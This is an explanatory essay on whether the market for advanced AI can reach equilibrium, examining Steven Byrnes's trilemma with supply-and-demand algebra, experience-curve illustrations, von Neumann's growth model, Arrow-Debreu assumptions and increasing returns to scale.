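# Can the market for advanced AI reach equilibrium? Supply, demand and the predictions of growth models

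## Supply, demand and three meanings of equilibrium

The economics of advanced AI studies what happens to prices, wages and growth when machines can do most of the work that people do now. Suppose that computer chips, electricity and remotely operated robots can together do a skilled person's work. Would they become cheap or expensive? Factories make chips and robots, so greater demand should in time bring a larger and cheaper supply. But these machines would also take jobs, do research and found companies, so a greater supply could create more demand. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) asked this question in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* and concluded that the price would never settle. Whether he is right, and whether his conclusion should surprise an economist, depends on what "equilibrium" means, and people who argue about AI use the word in three ways.

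### What the analysis assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the work able human adults can do, including research and running a firm, using robots for physical work. Some economists leave out physical work. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models, defines AGI as AI that can do cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans.

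Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term describes effects rather than abilities. An AI that could do any job might change little for years if firms were slow to adopt it, and an AI with large gaps in its abilities might still transform the economy. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, trace the idea to Holden Karnofsky, who set it out at the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2016. They also mention a numerical marker, real output growing by at least 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the average of the industrial era. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a much lower bar from the same three economists, growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) at three to five times its historical rate. A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive is hard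 to interpret unless the forecaster says which definition it uses.

Most of the analysis is conditional. In their introduction to the conference volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say that contributors to a 2025 meeting at Stanford were told to assume the technology exists and work out what follows. Byrnes also assumes free markets, the rule of law and no takeover by the AI itself, though he considers these assumptions highly dubious. Growth models depend on them too, because a model in which owners collect the income from their machines assumes that no person or AI has seized those machines.

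### Supply, demand and time

A demand curve gives the quantity that buyers want at each price. It slopes down because people buy less when the price is higher. A supply curve gives the quantity that sellers offer at each price, and it usually slopes up. The curves cross at the one price where the two quantities match. If the price is above that level, some goods go unsold and sellers cut prices. If it is below, goods run out and sellers find they can charge more.

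Byrnes, answering a reader, used the example of demand for socks quadrupling overnight. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a region's buyers spend $5,000 a week on socks whatever the price, so at $5 a pair they buy 1,000 pairs. Then a fashion raises their weekly spending to $20,000. At $5 they would want 4,000 pairs, far more than the existing mills can make. With overtime the mills make 1,250 pairs, and the price rises to $16, where buyers want exactly that many. A new mill is very profitable at that price, so investors build some.

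| Stage | Price per pair | Pairs sold per week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fashion | $5 | 1,000 |
| A few weeks into it | $16 | 1,250 |
| After new mills open | $5 | 4,000 |
| After larger volume brings cheaper methods | $4 | 5,000 |

The fashion shifted the demand curve because buyers wanted more socks at every price. The mills' overtime was a movement along their supply curve, a response to a higher price with the same equipment. OpenStax's *Changes in Equilibrium Price and Quantity*, a chapter of a free textbook, warns students against confusing a shift in a curve with a movement along it, and states that a shift in one curve never causes a shift in the other. The new mills seem to break this rule, because they were built in response to the high price and shifted the short-run supply curve. Economists keep the rule by drawing a separate long-run supply curve, which already includes every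 mill worth building at each price.

The rule works for socks because the number of socks in the world has almost no effect on anyone's reasons for buying another pair. But if AI can found companies, the amount already in use helps determine how much more buyers want at any given price, so two curves drawn independently of each other may no longer describe the market. Even without that complication, when both curves shift to the right, the quantity sold rises but the price can go up or down, depending on which shift is larger.

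Elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to another, in percentages. The sock buyers have a price elasticity of one, which is why their spending is the same $20,000 in each of the last three rows. OpenStax's *Elasticity and Pricing* gives estimates of 0.20 for electricity and 1.44 for computers. Taken at face value, these mean that a 10 percent price cut makes people buy 2 percent more electricity and spend less on it, while the same cut makes them buy about 14 percent more computers and spend more on them. These figures come from studies of ordinary buyers and may be a poor guide to what data centres would do. If the price elasticity of demand for AI is above one, cheaper AI brings its sellers more revenue, which they can use to build the next round of supply.

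Demand and supply both tend to be less elastic in the short run, so a sudden change moves prices first and quantities later. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), classified prices by how long supply has to respond. Over days, supply is the stock on hand. Over months, it is what existing plants can make, and over several years, it is what new plants can make. Over generations, it changes with knowledge, population and capital. For AI, the first three correspond to chips already in data centres, chips that existing factories can make, and chips from factories not yet built. Marshall also described a case close to that of AI in a footnote. If demand keeps growing faster than producers can keep up with, the price can keep rising for several years, even though slower growth in demand for the same good would have lowered it.

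### Clearing, resting and growing in balance

OpenStax's *Demand, Supply, and Equilibrium in Markets for Goods and Services* describes equilibrium both as the point where quantity supplied equals quantity demanded and as a point from which the market has no tendency to move. These descriptions are equivalent in a textbook market with fixed curves, but they may not be for AI.

Market clearing means only that, at the current price, the quantity sellers offer equals the quantity buyers want. The market clears in every row of the sock table, including the $16 row. "No equilibrium" in this sense would mean that no price makes the quantities match. A waiting list for chips is only weak evidence of this, since the seller may have chosen to charge less than the market-clearing price.

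A resting point is a price and quantity that, once reached, stay the same unless something outside the market changes. The $16 price is not a resting point, because it attracts new mills that bring the price down. The $5 price with 4,000 pairs is a resting point if costs have stopped falling. If costs are still falling, the price moves towards $4. Marshall's version was the "stationary state", which he described as a fiction. In it, people are born, work and die, but production and consumption stay the same, so the normal price never changes.

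If AI had no equilibrium in this sense, it would mean that every price sets off changes that overturn it. High prices lead to more factories, low prices lead to more uses, and neither process runs out. This is a stronger claim than the familiar one that weather, wars and fashions keep prices from settling in practice, because here the disturbance comes from inside the market. The claim has a precedent in writers Marshall mentioned, who held that goods whose cost falls as output grows have no equilibrium at all. Marshall did not go that far, though he thought the static theory "barely even an introduction" to how such industries develop.

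On a balanced growth path, quantities rise at constant rates while relative prices and income shares stay constant. This is the equivalent, for a growing economy, of a state of rest. Marshall saw that most features of his stationary state would survive in a place where population and wealth grew at about the same rate, so long as land was not scarce and production methods changed little. Modern growth theory started from two regularities that Nicholas Kaldor described in 1957: output per person grows at a roughly constant rate, and the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, is also roughly constant. Trammell and Korinek note that these facts have held up well across industrial countries, but that constant growth is a recent anomaly in the longer span of history.

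An economy has no equilibrium in this sense if its growth rate keeps changing or if one group's share of income slides towards zero. The extreme case is explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, though some authors use the term for any growth of about 30 percent a year or more. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the longer first version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2020) distinguish growth that accelerates without limit from growth so fast that output becomes infinite at a finite date. Infinite output is physically impossible, and growth cannot accelerate forever either. Trammell and Korinek treat both kinds of growth as paths an economy might follow for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short.

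Much of the disagreement about whether the AI market can reach equilibrium comes from using the word in different senses. Markets clear at every moment in most of the models that predict explosive growth, so an economist who says the AI market will be in equilibrium and a critic who denies it can both be right. A price can also stay constant while the quantity grows without end, as it would if demand for socks rose a few percent every year and new mills kept meeting it at $5.

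A reader of Byrnes's essay raised a further ambiguity by asking what units the price is in. The price of a chip could fall as a fraction of the whole economy and still stay close to the value of what the chip can produce. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2024) makes the related point that only relative prices matter. Computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper while energy, food and housing become more expensive, but AI cannot make everything cheap, because relative prices cannot all fall at once.

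### Production functions, wages and fixed factors

In growth models, economists usually study whether a whole economy has a balanced growth path by using a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs used. In the simplest version, output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings and often AI) and labour L.

The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more unit of work. Under competition it is also the wage, because a firm that paid less would lose its workers to a rival. Most of these models assume full employment for simplicity, so a collapsing wage in a model may correspond to mass unemployment in reality. They also usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. Trammell and Korinek defend this assumption by imagining a second Earth with the same people and machines, which would presumably produce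 as much as the first. With constant returns, wages and capital income add up exactly to total output.

A common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = (AK)^a × (BL)^(1−a)

A and B stand for technology that makes capital and labour more productive, and a is a number between zero and one. The labour share is always 1−a, however many machines there are. If a is one third, close to the historical share of capital in rich countries, workers receive two thirds. This makes Cobb-Douglas convenient, but it is a poor tool for asking whether AI will shrink the labour share, because the formula assumes that the share stays constant.

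The constant-elasticity form (CES) leaves it open:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here ρ = (ε−1)/ε, where ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. As ε approaches one, a version of the formula with fixed weights on the two inputs becomes Cobb-Douglas. We can see the effect of ε in an economy that starts with 100 units each of capital and labour, with A and B equal to one and each input earning half of income, and then increases its capital tenfold.

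| Elasticity of substitution | Output multiplies by | Labour share moves from 50% to | Wage multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 91% | 3.3 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 24% | 2.1 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, labour is the bottleneck, and output cannot double however much capital is added, but capital alone can drive growth without limit when the elasticity is 2. The wage rises in all three rows, even the one where the labour share halves, so a falling labour share does not imply a falling wage. Extra capital leaves the wage unchanged only when machines and workers are perfect substitutes.

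Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity at one or below. At that level, sustained growth requires technology that makes labour more productive. Rich countries have achieved this at about 2 percent a year while capital kept pace, which results in a balanced growth path. Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. However, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that models of this kind, which are built on an aggregate production function, do not consider demand. They describe what an economy can produce and how the income is divided, and assume that somebody buys the output.

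The second-Earth argument fails when an input such as land does not grow with investment, because doubling machines and workers on the same land less than doubles output. Korinek describes land as the scarce input in the agrarian past and labour as the scarce input since industrialisation, and suggests that land, raw materials or energy may be the next once machines can reproduce what workers do. If nothing can replace the fixed input well, it eventually stops growth, and its owners' share of income rises towards 100 percent. Owners of natural resources now receive less than 5 percent of income, which Trammell and Korinek take as a sign that no hard limit is near. But labour became the scarce input only after machines became plentiful, and the share going to natural resources could also become very high if everything else became abundant.

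## Byrnes's argument that the price of AI has no resting point

Byrnes argues that the AI market has no resting point. His argument combines two rules of thumb that economists normally apply separately, one to people and the other to manufactured goods.

### The trilemma

The rule about people is that an economy has no "lump of labour", meaning no fixed amount of work. When a population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people find new things to do and the demand for workers catches up. Byrnes adds that, if anything, labour ends up worth more, as in dense cities. AGI by definition can do what ambitious people do, so the rule should cover it too. However many AIs there were, they would keep finding profitable work, and the chips, electricity and robots that run them would stay expensive.

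The rule about goods is the experience curve, in which unit cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The usual example is solar panels, whose price fell by 20 percent per doubling for more than four decades, according to Our World in Data. Factories make the hardware that AGI runs on, so a rise in demand should, after a delay, bring the price down. Byrnes guesses, based on how much calculation a human brain does, that superhuman AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour at early 2025 prices, and less as production grew.

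So AI labour should be both expensive and cheap. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (January 2025), Byrnes applies both rules at once. If an extra AI can always do work worth much more than the AI costs to build, investors always have a reason to build another, and the world economy grows by far more than 100 percent a year. That breaks a third rule, that the world economy does not grow that fast. Byrnes calls the result a trilemma, because he thinks nobody can believe all three rules about AGI without contradiction. He rejects the rule about growth. Anyone who wants to keep it has to explain why AIs would run out of useful things to do, or why factories could not make them cheaply.

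Human wages depend on whether AI labour stays expensive. If it does, people can earn a living alongside it. Byrnes illustrates this with Bob, an excellent employee whose roommate Alice is better at everything. Bob still gets a good job, because the local economy can use more than one worker. A reader objected that people would be less like Bob than like Carl, who is among the worst workers in town and struggles to find any job even now. The reader added that if AIs outnumbered people a hundred to one, an unemployment rate of 1 percent could mean that every human was out of work. Byrnes agreed. He had told Bob's story to explain what follows from the rule about people. He himself expects AI to be cheap and humans to be about as employable as a moody seven-year-old is today.

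### Is AGI labour or capital?

In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, published in August 2025, Byrnes partly blamed the words "labour" and "capital" for mistaken thinking about future AI. The words nominally separate human workers from everything else, but he argues that economists attach further assumptions to each, and that these do not hold for AGI. He had given an example in the discussion of the January essay. If a trillion hammers appeared in his town, people would have to dispose of them, and the price of a hammer would fall towards zero. In his view, economists class AGI as capital, like hammers, and so expect the world to need only a certain amount of it, whereas a trillion AIs would look for something to do.

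The label also affects how quickly people expect AI to spread. Firms usually take years to adopt new machines. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes Byrnes's answer that AGI could do the same things that let skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy at once. Patel argues that if present systems were really like people on a server, firms would take them on faster than they hire humans, so he reads slow adoption as a sign of missing abilities.

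A commenter, jmh, thought the attack unfair because economists have long had the concept of human capital, which covers skills and knowledge. Another reader quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that AI is partly an increase in labour, partly in capital and partly in productivity. Byrnes replied that he was describing the reflexes of many economists rather than their formal models, which narrows his claim considerably. A modeller can treat AI as either labour or capital in a production function, but the result depends on whether the AI still needs people to work with it. Extra hammers are worth less and less because they need people to use them, whereas AGI as Byrnes defines it can work without people.

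### The race between the curves

Byrnes describes the market as a race between supply and demand. A high price makes producing AI very profitable, so the supply curve moves quickly to the right, while a low price makes finding new uses for AI very profitable, so the demand curve moves quickly to the right. At prices in between, both curves move. The price depends on which has been moving faster, and Byrnes complains that people assume an answer instead of arguing for one. When a reader assumed that AI would be cheap, he asked them to imagine a witch who destroys nearly all the world's chips and permits one new chip a day. Buyers would then bid the price up to the most that a chip could earn anywhere in the world.

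A little algebra makes the race easier to follow. Let Q be the amount of AI labour that people buy in a year and P its price:

Demand: Q = A P^(−e)

Supply: Q = B P^h

Here e and h are the price elasticities of demand and supply, and a larger A or B means a curve further to the right. The market clears where the two amounts match, at P = (A/B)^(1/(e+h)). If A grows at the rate gA and B at the rate gB, then

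growth of price = (gA − gB)/(e + h)

growth of quantity = (h gA + e gB)/(e + h)

In the table, both elasticities equal one. The growth rates are in log terms, so a quantity with a rate of 75 percent slightly more than doubles each year.

| Demand curve moves at | Supply curve moves at | Price changes by | Quantity grows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | −15% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 75% |
| 90% | 60% | +15% | 75% |

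Forecasting the price therefore requires an argument about the difference between the two speeds. The forecast is also sensitive to the elasticities. If both were 0.5 instead of one, the price in the first row would fall by 30 percent a year, while quantity would grow at the same rate as before.

A reader of the January essay had made much the same point in words, that the price depends on the relative strength of two shifts. Byrnes objected to the word "shift" because it suggests that the curves move to new positions and stop. If something held the supply curve still, he wrote, the demand curve would settle. If something then held the demand curve there, the supply curve would settle to the right of where it started. With neither held, both curves keep moving "until the surface of Earth is plastered with solar cells and factories".

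The price of AI can still settle even if the supply and demand curves never stop moving. The middle row of the table has a constant price, and Byrnes's own account includes a force that pushes the market towards it. Suppose both curves move at 75 percent a year when an hour of AI labour costs $1, and each doubling of the price adds 10 points to the speed of supply and takes 10 points off the speed of demand. At $2, supply moves at 85 percent and demand at 65, so the price falls by 10 percent a year. The fall slows as the price approaches $1 and stops there. At 50 cents, the same forces raise the price. Quantity grows by 75 percent a year throughout. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1930s that an economy can in principle expand for ever at constant relative prices.

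The experience curve keeps the price moving. Investors look at the margin between price and cost, so if cost falls with every doubling of production, the price at which supply and demand grow at the same pace falls too. The argument that the price never settles therefore depends on how long costs keep falling, whereas the quantity would never settle as long as demand kept growing.

### When AI creates demand for AI

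Byrnes gives no equations for the feedback between making AI and using it. The illustration below uses the simplest formulas that fit his description, and nothing in it is an estimate.

Let X be all the AI hardware ever made, and suppose that competition keeps the price equal to unit cost:

P = c X^(−b)

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) call this relation Wright's law. The number b gives the strength of the experience curve, and a 20 percent fall in cost per doubling corresponds to b = 0.32. Next, suppose that yearly purchases rise when the price falls, with elasticity e, and also rise with the amount of AI already made, as X^g. Purchases are what adds to X, so

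dX/dt = K X^(g + be)

where K is a constant. The number g shows how far AI creates demand for more AI. With hammers it is zero. When it is one, doubling the AI ever made doubles the amount that buyers want at a given price, which is a strict version of the rule that work never runs out.

Everything then depends on whether the exponent g + be is below or above one. Suppose X starts out growing at 50 percent a year:

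| Exponent | Each doubling compared with the one before | Growth rate after ten doublings | X becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | takes 41% longer | 1.6% | never |
| 1 | takes the same time | 50% | never |
| 1.1 | takes 7% less time | 100% | after 20 years |
| 1.5 | takes 29% less time | 1,600% | after 4 years |

The infinities only mean that the formula must fail before that date. For one thing, it leaves out the time needed to build a factory.

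Falling costs alone don't guarantee explosive growth. With g at zero and costs falling 20 percent per doubling, the elasticity of demand would have to exceed about 3.1, more than twice the textbook estimate of 1.44 for computers. At 1.44 the exponent is only 0.46, and the boom fades. Manufactured products normally follow this pattern, getting cheaper and spreading until nearly everybody who wants one has it.

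If g is one, however, any experience curve raises the exponent above one. Byrnes's first two rules, read strictly, therefore imply accelerating growth in the amount of AI, and that part of the trilemma is sound. If costs stopped falling, the same reading would give steady exponential growth at a constant price.

The uncertain cases lie in between. If demand for AI is as elastic as demand for computers, g has to exceed 0.54, which means that doubling the AI ever made must raise the amount buyers want at a given price by at least 45 percent. Nobody has measured g for AGI, because nobody has observed a market in which the product itself founds companies. The history of human labour suggests a value near one, while the history of tools suggests a much lower one. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, a later essay, argues that the maths in economic papers is usually right and that their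 predictions come mostly from the economist's choice of assumptions and concepts. That applies here too, because the assumed value of g largely determines whether the model predicts that the price will settle.

The experience curve supports Byrnes's argument less strongly than it seems to. Nagy and colleagues compare Wright's law with a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, regardless of how much is produced. The two are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially, because cumulative output then also grows exponentially with time. But they have different implications for AI. If cost falls only with time, a surge in demand does not make it fall faster, and for any g below one the growth of X settles at a constant rate instead of accelerating. If g is one, growth still accelerates, because a steadily falling price keeps adding buyers to a demand that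 already doubles whenever X does.

To show that such loops exist, Byrnes points to humanity, which grew from a few thousand hominins to 8 billion people with an $80 trillion economy, and to cyanobacteria, single-celled organisms that can copy themselves in a day using sunlight and common materials. The bacteria show that a factory able to build another factory is physically possible and can be fast. But they constantly run short of light or nutrients, so their population in a pond does not keep doubling every day. Human growth took many thousands of years, which Byrnes attributes to the limited number of humans available to start things.

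The amount of AI could also double every few months while AI remained a small part of world output. The trilemma requires AI to produce most of what the world produces, and that output to show up in GDP. Byrnes doubts the second condition in the August essay. He argues that if a new technology is cheap while regulation keeps other sectors expensive, the world could change beyond recognition without much growth in GDP. A reader answered that any change that transformed many industries would show up in real GDP. If Byrnes is right, he has weakened his own trilemma, because all three rules could then hold together: AI keeps finding work, AI gets cheaper, and measured growth stays modest. The January argument is easier to defend as a claim about physical output, such as chips, robots and power stations, than as a claim about GDP.

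### Objections and replies

Some objections to Byrnes concern only his wording. A reader of the August essay pointed out that a market with AGI can still clear at any moment, as it does in the algebra above. Byrnes replied that they differed more in emphasis than in content. By "equilibrium" he meant a state in which price, producers' cost and buyers' value have converged and nobody has a reason to expand. He wrote that with AGI, value would stay far above cost "all the way to Dyson spheres", which are swarms of solar collectors built around a star.

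The objection about the units of the price is more fundamental. The reader who raised it argued that Byrnes's two rules conflict only if the value an ambitious adult can produce remains a roughly constant fraction of the whole economy, which it would not in an economy that doubles every year. Suppose, for illustration, that wages rise from $30 an hour to $60, while an hour of computing on a good chip falls from $2 to 2 cents and an acre of land rises from $10,000 to $1 million. An hour of work then buys 200 times as much computing as before but one fiftieth as much land, so whether labour has become expensive or cheap depends on what the worker needs to buy.

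Another reader used the point to describe a future in which human labour loses most of its value measured in computing, but manufactured goods lose value even faster, so ordinary people live in luxury while being very poor compared with the owners of capital. Byrnes said he basically agreed, provided that some humans own part of the new economy, that nobody takes it from them, and that laws still protect people from things like new kinds of pollution. This weakens a step in his January essay, which goes directly from a low price for AI to wages too low to live on. A low price in dollars or in chips does not establish that conclusion without further assumptions about food and housing. The exchange does not affect his argument about growth, and the reader's future depends on very fast growth to make goods so cheap.

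One reader made the related complaint that there will be many markets for AI labour rather than one. Supply may outgrow demand in bookkeeping but not in drug research, and an average price would then be uninformative. Suppose that buyers pay for 900 hours of routine AI work at $1 an hour and 100 hours of research at $100, an average of $10.90. A year later they buy 9,000 routine hours at 50 cents and 200 research hours at $150. The average has fallen by about two thirds, to $3.75, even though the price of research has risen by 50%. The reader compared this with average earnings in the United States, which jumped during the COVID-19 pandemic, apparently because the mix of jobs people were still doing had changed. Another reader distinguished markets by the age of the AI, expecting two-year-old AI to be cheap and the newest to be expensive. These differences matter for predicting what a particular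 worker will compete against, but the case for rapid growth still holds if the markets in which demand keeps up are large enough.

jmh asked where the additional demand was supposed to come from. Under Say's law, the principle that people pay for goods with what they have produced themselves, higher demand for one thing has to come from higher production of something else, and those resources already have uses. Byrnes answered with population growth. More people produce more of nearly everything and buy more of nearly everything, with no violation of Say's law, and he would simply replace "humans" with "AGIs" in that sentence. The answer works if AIs or their owners spend what the AIs earn, which leaves open whether the output needs human consumers at the end of the chain.

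Scarcity is the objection that could overturn Byrnes's conclusion. A reader of the August essay expected chips, electricity and the materials behind them to become harder to obtain as production expanded, and added that organisations lose efficiency as they grow. Byrnes had a good reply to the point about organisations, which was that firms of a better size can undercut a bloated one, and a market can hold any number of them. He also argued that AGI needs no rare materials. Brains run on sugar, water and oxygen, so it must be possible to make a human-level computer from common ingredients. He added that there is plenty of open land for solar cells, and that people or AIs will design around any component that runs short.

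We can add scarcity to the illustration. Suppose that doubling the yearly output of AI hardware, with the same experience behind it, multiplies unit cost by 2^s, because producers have to use worse sites and dearer power. Growth then accelerates only if

g + e(b − s) > 1

In the strict case, with g at one, this reduces to b > s, meaning that learning has to lower costs faster than scarcity raises them. Scarcity exactly cancels a 20 percent learning effect when doubling yearly output adds 25 percent to unit cost. With g at 0.8 and an elasticity of 1.44, an increase of about 14 percent is enough to stop the acceleration. These figures are not extreme for an industry that is trying to double every year and needs new mines, chip factories and power lines to do it.

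Byrnes's reply is mostly about what is possible once engineers have had time to redesign things, when s may well be small. The reader was worried about how long that would take. Redesigning a large part of the supply chain involves many steps that must happen in sequence, and the slowest sets the pace. Both can be right, in which case growth would be slow at first, while s is high, and could accelerate later. Scarcity would not necessarily benefit workers. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, bases its case for very low wages on essential inputs that nobody can expand quickly.

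Even on Byrnes's assumptions, the expansion on Earth would be short. People now use energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the planet. Energy use could double 13 times before reaching that limit, so an economy that doubled its energy use every year would have to expand beyond Earth, or stop growing in this way, within about 13 years.

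## Von Neumann's growing economy and the conditions for equilibrium

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), John von Neumann set out the conditions under which an economy can expand forever at constant relative prices, with every quantity growing at the same rate. He first presented the work at Princeton in 1932 and published it in German some years before the English version.

### An economy that makes goods from goods

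The model has a list of goods and a list of processes. Each process uses up some goods and delivers others one period later, so chips can go into making robots that help make more chips. Von Neumann split longer processes into stages and treated a worn machine as a different good from a new one. He assumed constant returns to scale and unlimited supplies of labour and natural resources. He also assumed that people reinvest all their income beyond the necessities of life, which he counted as inputs to production.

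He then looked for quantities, prices, a growth rate and an interest rate that satisfy two conditions. First, the economy cannot use more of a good than it has made, and any good left over has a price of zero. Second, no process earns more than the rate of interest, and producers abandon any process that earns less. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists. Several sets of quantities and prices may satisfy the conditions, but they all have the same growth rate, which equals the interest rate. For this last result, he assumed that every process uses or makes every good, if only in a tiny amount. Otherwise the economy could break up into separate groups of industries.

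Suppose that an economy has only two goods and one way of making each. The numbers are invented.

| To make | Chips used up | Robots used up |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| One robot | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In one example, an economy starts with 400 chips and 300 robots. Making 800 chips takes 160 chips and 240 robots, and making 600 robots takes 240 chips and 60 robots. Together these use all 400 chips and all 300 robots. A year later the economy has twice as many of each, still with four chips to every three robots, and it can double again.

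Suppose a chip and a robot each cost $1. Making a chip takes 20 cents of chips and 30 cents of robots, and making a robot takes 40 cents of chips and 10 cents of robots. Either way, a producer spends 50 cents and sells the product for $1 a year later. If the interest rate is 100 percent, the whole gain goes to the lender, and no producer has a reason to switch from one good to the other. At other prices they would. With chips at $2 and robots at $1, a chip's inputs cost 70 cents and a robot's cost 90 cents, so making chips would return 186 percent and making robots only 11 percent.

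The economy cannot grow faster than this for long. At prices of $1, every dollar's worth of output takes 50 cents' worth of inputs to make, so a stock worth $700 can produce at most $1,400 worth of goods, whatever mix the producers choose. Von Neumann proved more generally that the fastest growth rate the technology allows equals the lowest interest rate at which no process makes a profit.

His proof uses the ratio of the value of all output to the value of all inputs. In the example, this ratio is two at any prices if the economy makes four chips for every three robots. It is also two for any quantities if the prices are equal. So someone choosing quantities to raise the ratio and an opponent choosing prices to lower it would both stop at these quantities and prices. Von Neumann pointed out that he had met the same kind of problem in the theory of games.

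### What the growing economy implies for AI

Byrnes's idea of equilibrium combines two conditions, that price has converged with cost and that nobody has a reason to expand. In the chip-and-robot economy, the first holds without the second. Price equals cost in von Neumann's economy once cost includes interest, but everybody keeps expanding because reinvestment earns that interest.

Von Neumann's assumption about labour fits AGI better than it fits people. An economy cannot double its human workforce every year to meet investors' demand, but it could double the number of machines that do the same work. AGI does not make his assumption about natural resources any more realistic, since a fixed resource with no substitute would still stop the doubling.

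The assumption about reinvestment matters less for prices. Suppose the owners consume half their income, so that out of goods worth $1,400 they take $350 and reinvest $1,050. Growth then falls from 100 percent to 50 percent a year, but the interest rate stays at 100 percent and the prices stay equal.

New technology does change the prices. If someone finds a way to make a chip from 0.3 chips and 0.1 robots, the economy can grow by 136 percent a year, and a robot becomes worth about 1.24 chips. A steady stream of such inventions would keep changing the relative price. But if learning reduced all four numbers in the table by the same percentage every year, a chip would always trade for one robot, even as growth accelerated. Constant relative prices therefore do not guarantee a balanced growth path.

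### What the Arrow–Debreu theorem assumes

Von Neumann looked only for growth in fixed proportions. In *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1954), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu asked the broader question of whether any set of prices clears every market at once, and proved that such prices exist under certain assumptions. They counted the same good at two dates as two different goods, so a single equilibrium could include an hour of AI work at $10 in one year and at $1 five years later. Their theorem does not imply that any price stops changing. It also covers only a finite number of dates, so unlike von Neumann's model it does not describe growth without end.

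AGI would strain some of the assumptions more than others. Arrow and Debreu assumed that no production plan could exactly reverse another by turning its outputs back into its inputs. They justified this on the grounds that production needs some labour and firms cannot produce labour. AGI would remove that justification, but the assumption would still hold because no firm can turn next year's robots back into this year's chips.

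Arrow and Debreu's model also leaves room for companies founded by AI systems, because its list of firms includes those that would enter the market only at the right prices. But the list must specify in advance everything that each firm could produce, and an AI that does research discovers possibilities that nobody could have listed.

The theorem also assumes a fixed set of consumers, each with their own preferences, possessions and shares in firms. AI systems that people own fit this assumption because they are goods. But if AI systems could own property and spend their earnings, building one would add a consumer. The number of consumers would then depend on how profitable it was to build them, and their builders might choose their preferences. Byrnes had answered jmh's question about where demand would come from by comparing AGIs with a growing human population. If the AIs themselves do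 the spending, the theorem doesn't cover the economy Byrnes describes.

Arrow and Debreu also assumed that everyone could survive on what they already own, before any trade, and still have something valuable to sell. Most workers in rich countries could not do that even now. This hardly matters while their wages buy far more than food, but it would if AI pushed wages very low. In the more realistic version of the theorem, each person can supply some useful kind of labour, which ensures that they have something to sell at a price above zero, but a wage of one cent an hour would be enough to satisfy this condition.

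Arrow and Debreu described a case in which no wage clears the market. Suppose, for example, that an economy has 100 machines, each needing one operator, and no other work. Suppose also that 150 people want a job at any wage above zero, since falling pay makes people more desperate for work. Then 50 people have no job at any wage above zero, however low. At a wage of zero nobody works, but firms want 100 operators. Arrow and Debreu noted that the problem disappears if people can turn their labour directly into something others want, as in domestic service.

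AGI might also strain the assumption that firms are price-takers, meaning that each treats the price as beyond its control. That is hard to believe of an industry with a few very large companies. This assumption is closely connected with the one AI seems most likely to violate, that returns to scale do not increase.

### When average cost falls with scale

Suppose that a company spends $1 billion training a model and then $1 on computing for each hour of work the model does.

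| Hours sold | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|
| 100 million | $11.00 |
| 1 billion | $2.00 |
| 10 billion | $1.10 |

Under perfect competition the price equals marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, which here is always $1. At that price the company loses its $1 billion however much it sells, so it would never have trained the model. At any higher price, a company that believed it could sell as much as it liked would want to sell an unlimited amount. The quantity supplied is therefore either zero or unlimited, and can't match any demand in between. *The Economics of Increasing Returns* (Heal, 1998), a survey of the subject, makes the same point about firms with increasing returns in general.

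In practice, a company in this position sets its own price and knows that it will sell less if it charges more. A monopoly, for example, might charge $3. The market therefore still has a price when the theorem fails, but not the competitive one. A government could instead pay for the training and hold the price at $1. According to Heal, economists were comfortable with this solution until later work, some of it Heal's own, showed that an economy run this way may have many equilibria, all of them inefficient. Heal also found it puzzling that competition seems to work well in practice even though economies of scale are common, and concluded that economists were far from fully understanding such economies.

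Marshall observed that if a firm's costs fall as it grows, the firm that first gets a good start will monopolize its trade. He thought this rarely happened, because firms decline as their founders lose energy and because many can sell only to their own circle of customers. The first reason may not apply to a company run by AI systems.

Marshall's main solution was to distinguish internal economies, which a firm gets from its own growth, from external economies, which every firm gets from the growth of the industry. If many chip makers share a pool of trained engineers and specialised suppliers, each may have constant returns while the industry's growth lowers costs for all of them. Each firm takes its costs as given, so competition survives. Nakano (2019), in *Edgeworth's formalization of parametric external economies*, credits John Chipman with formalising this idea in 1970 and traces a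 line from Chipman's work to Paul Romer's growth theory.

The distinction matters for the experience curve because the earlier illustration of demand for AI creating more demand assumed that competition keeps the price equal to unit cost. That assumption is reasonable if what one producer learns soon reaches the others. If each producer's lessons stay private, the one with the most experience has the lowest costs and can drive out the rest.

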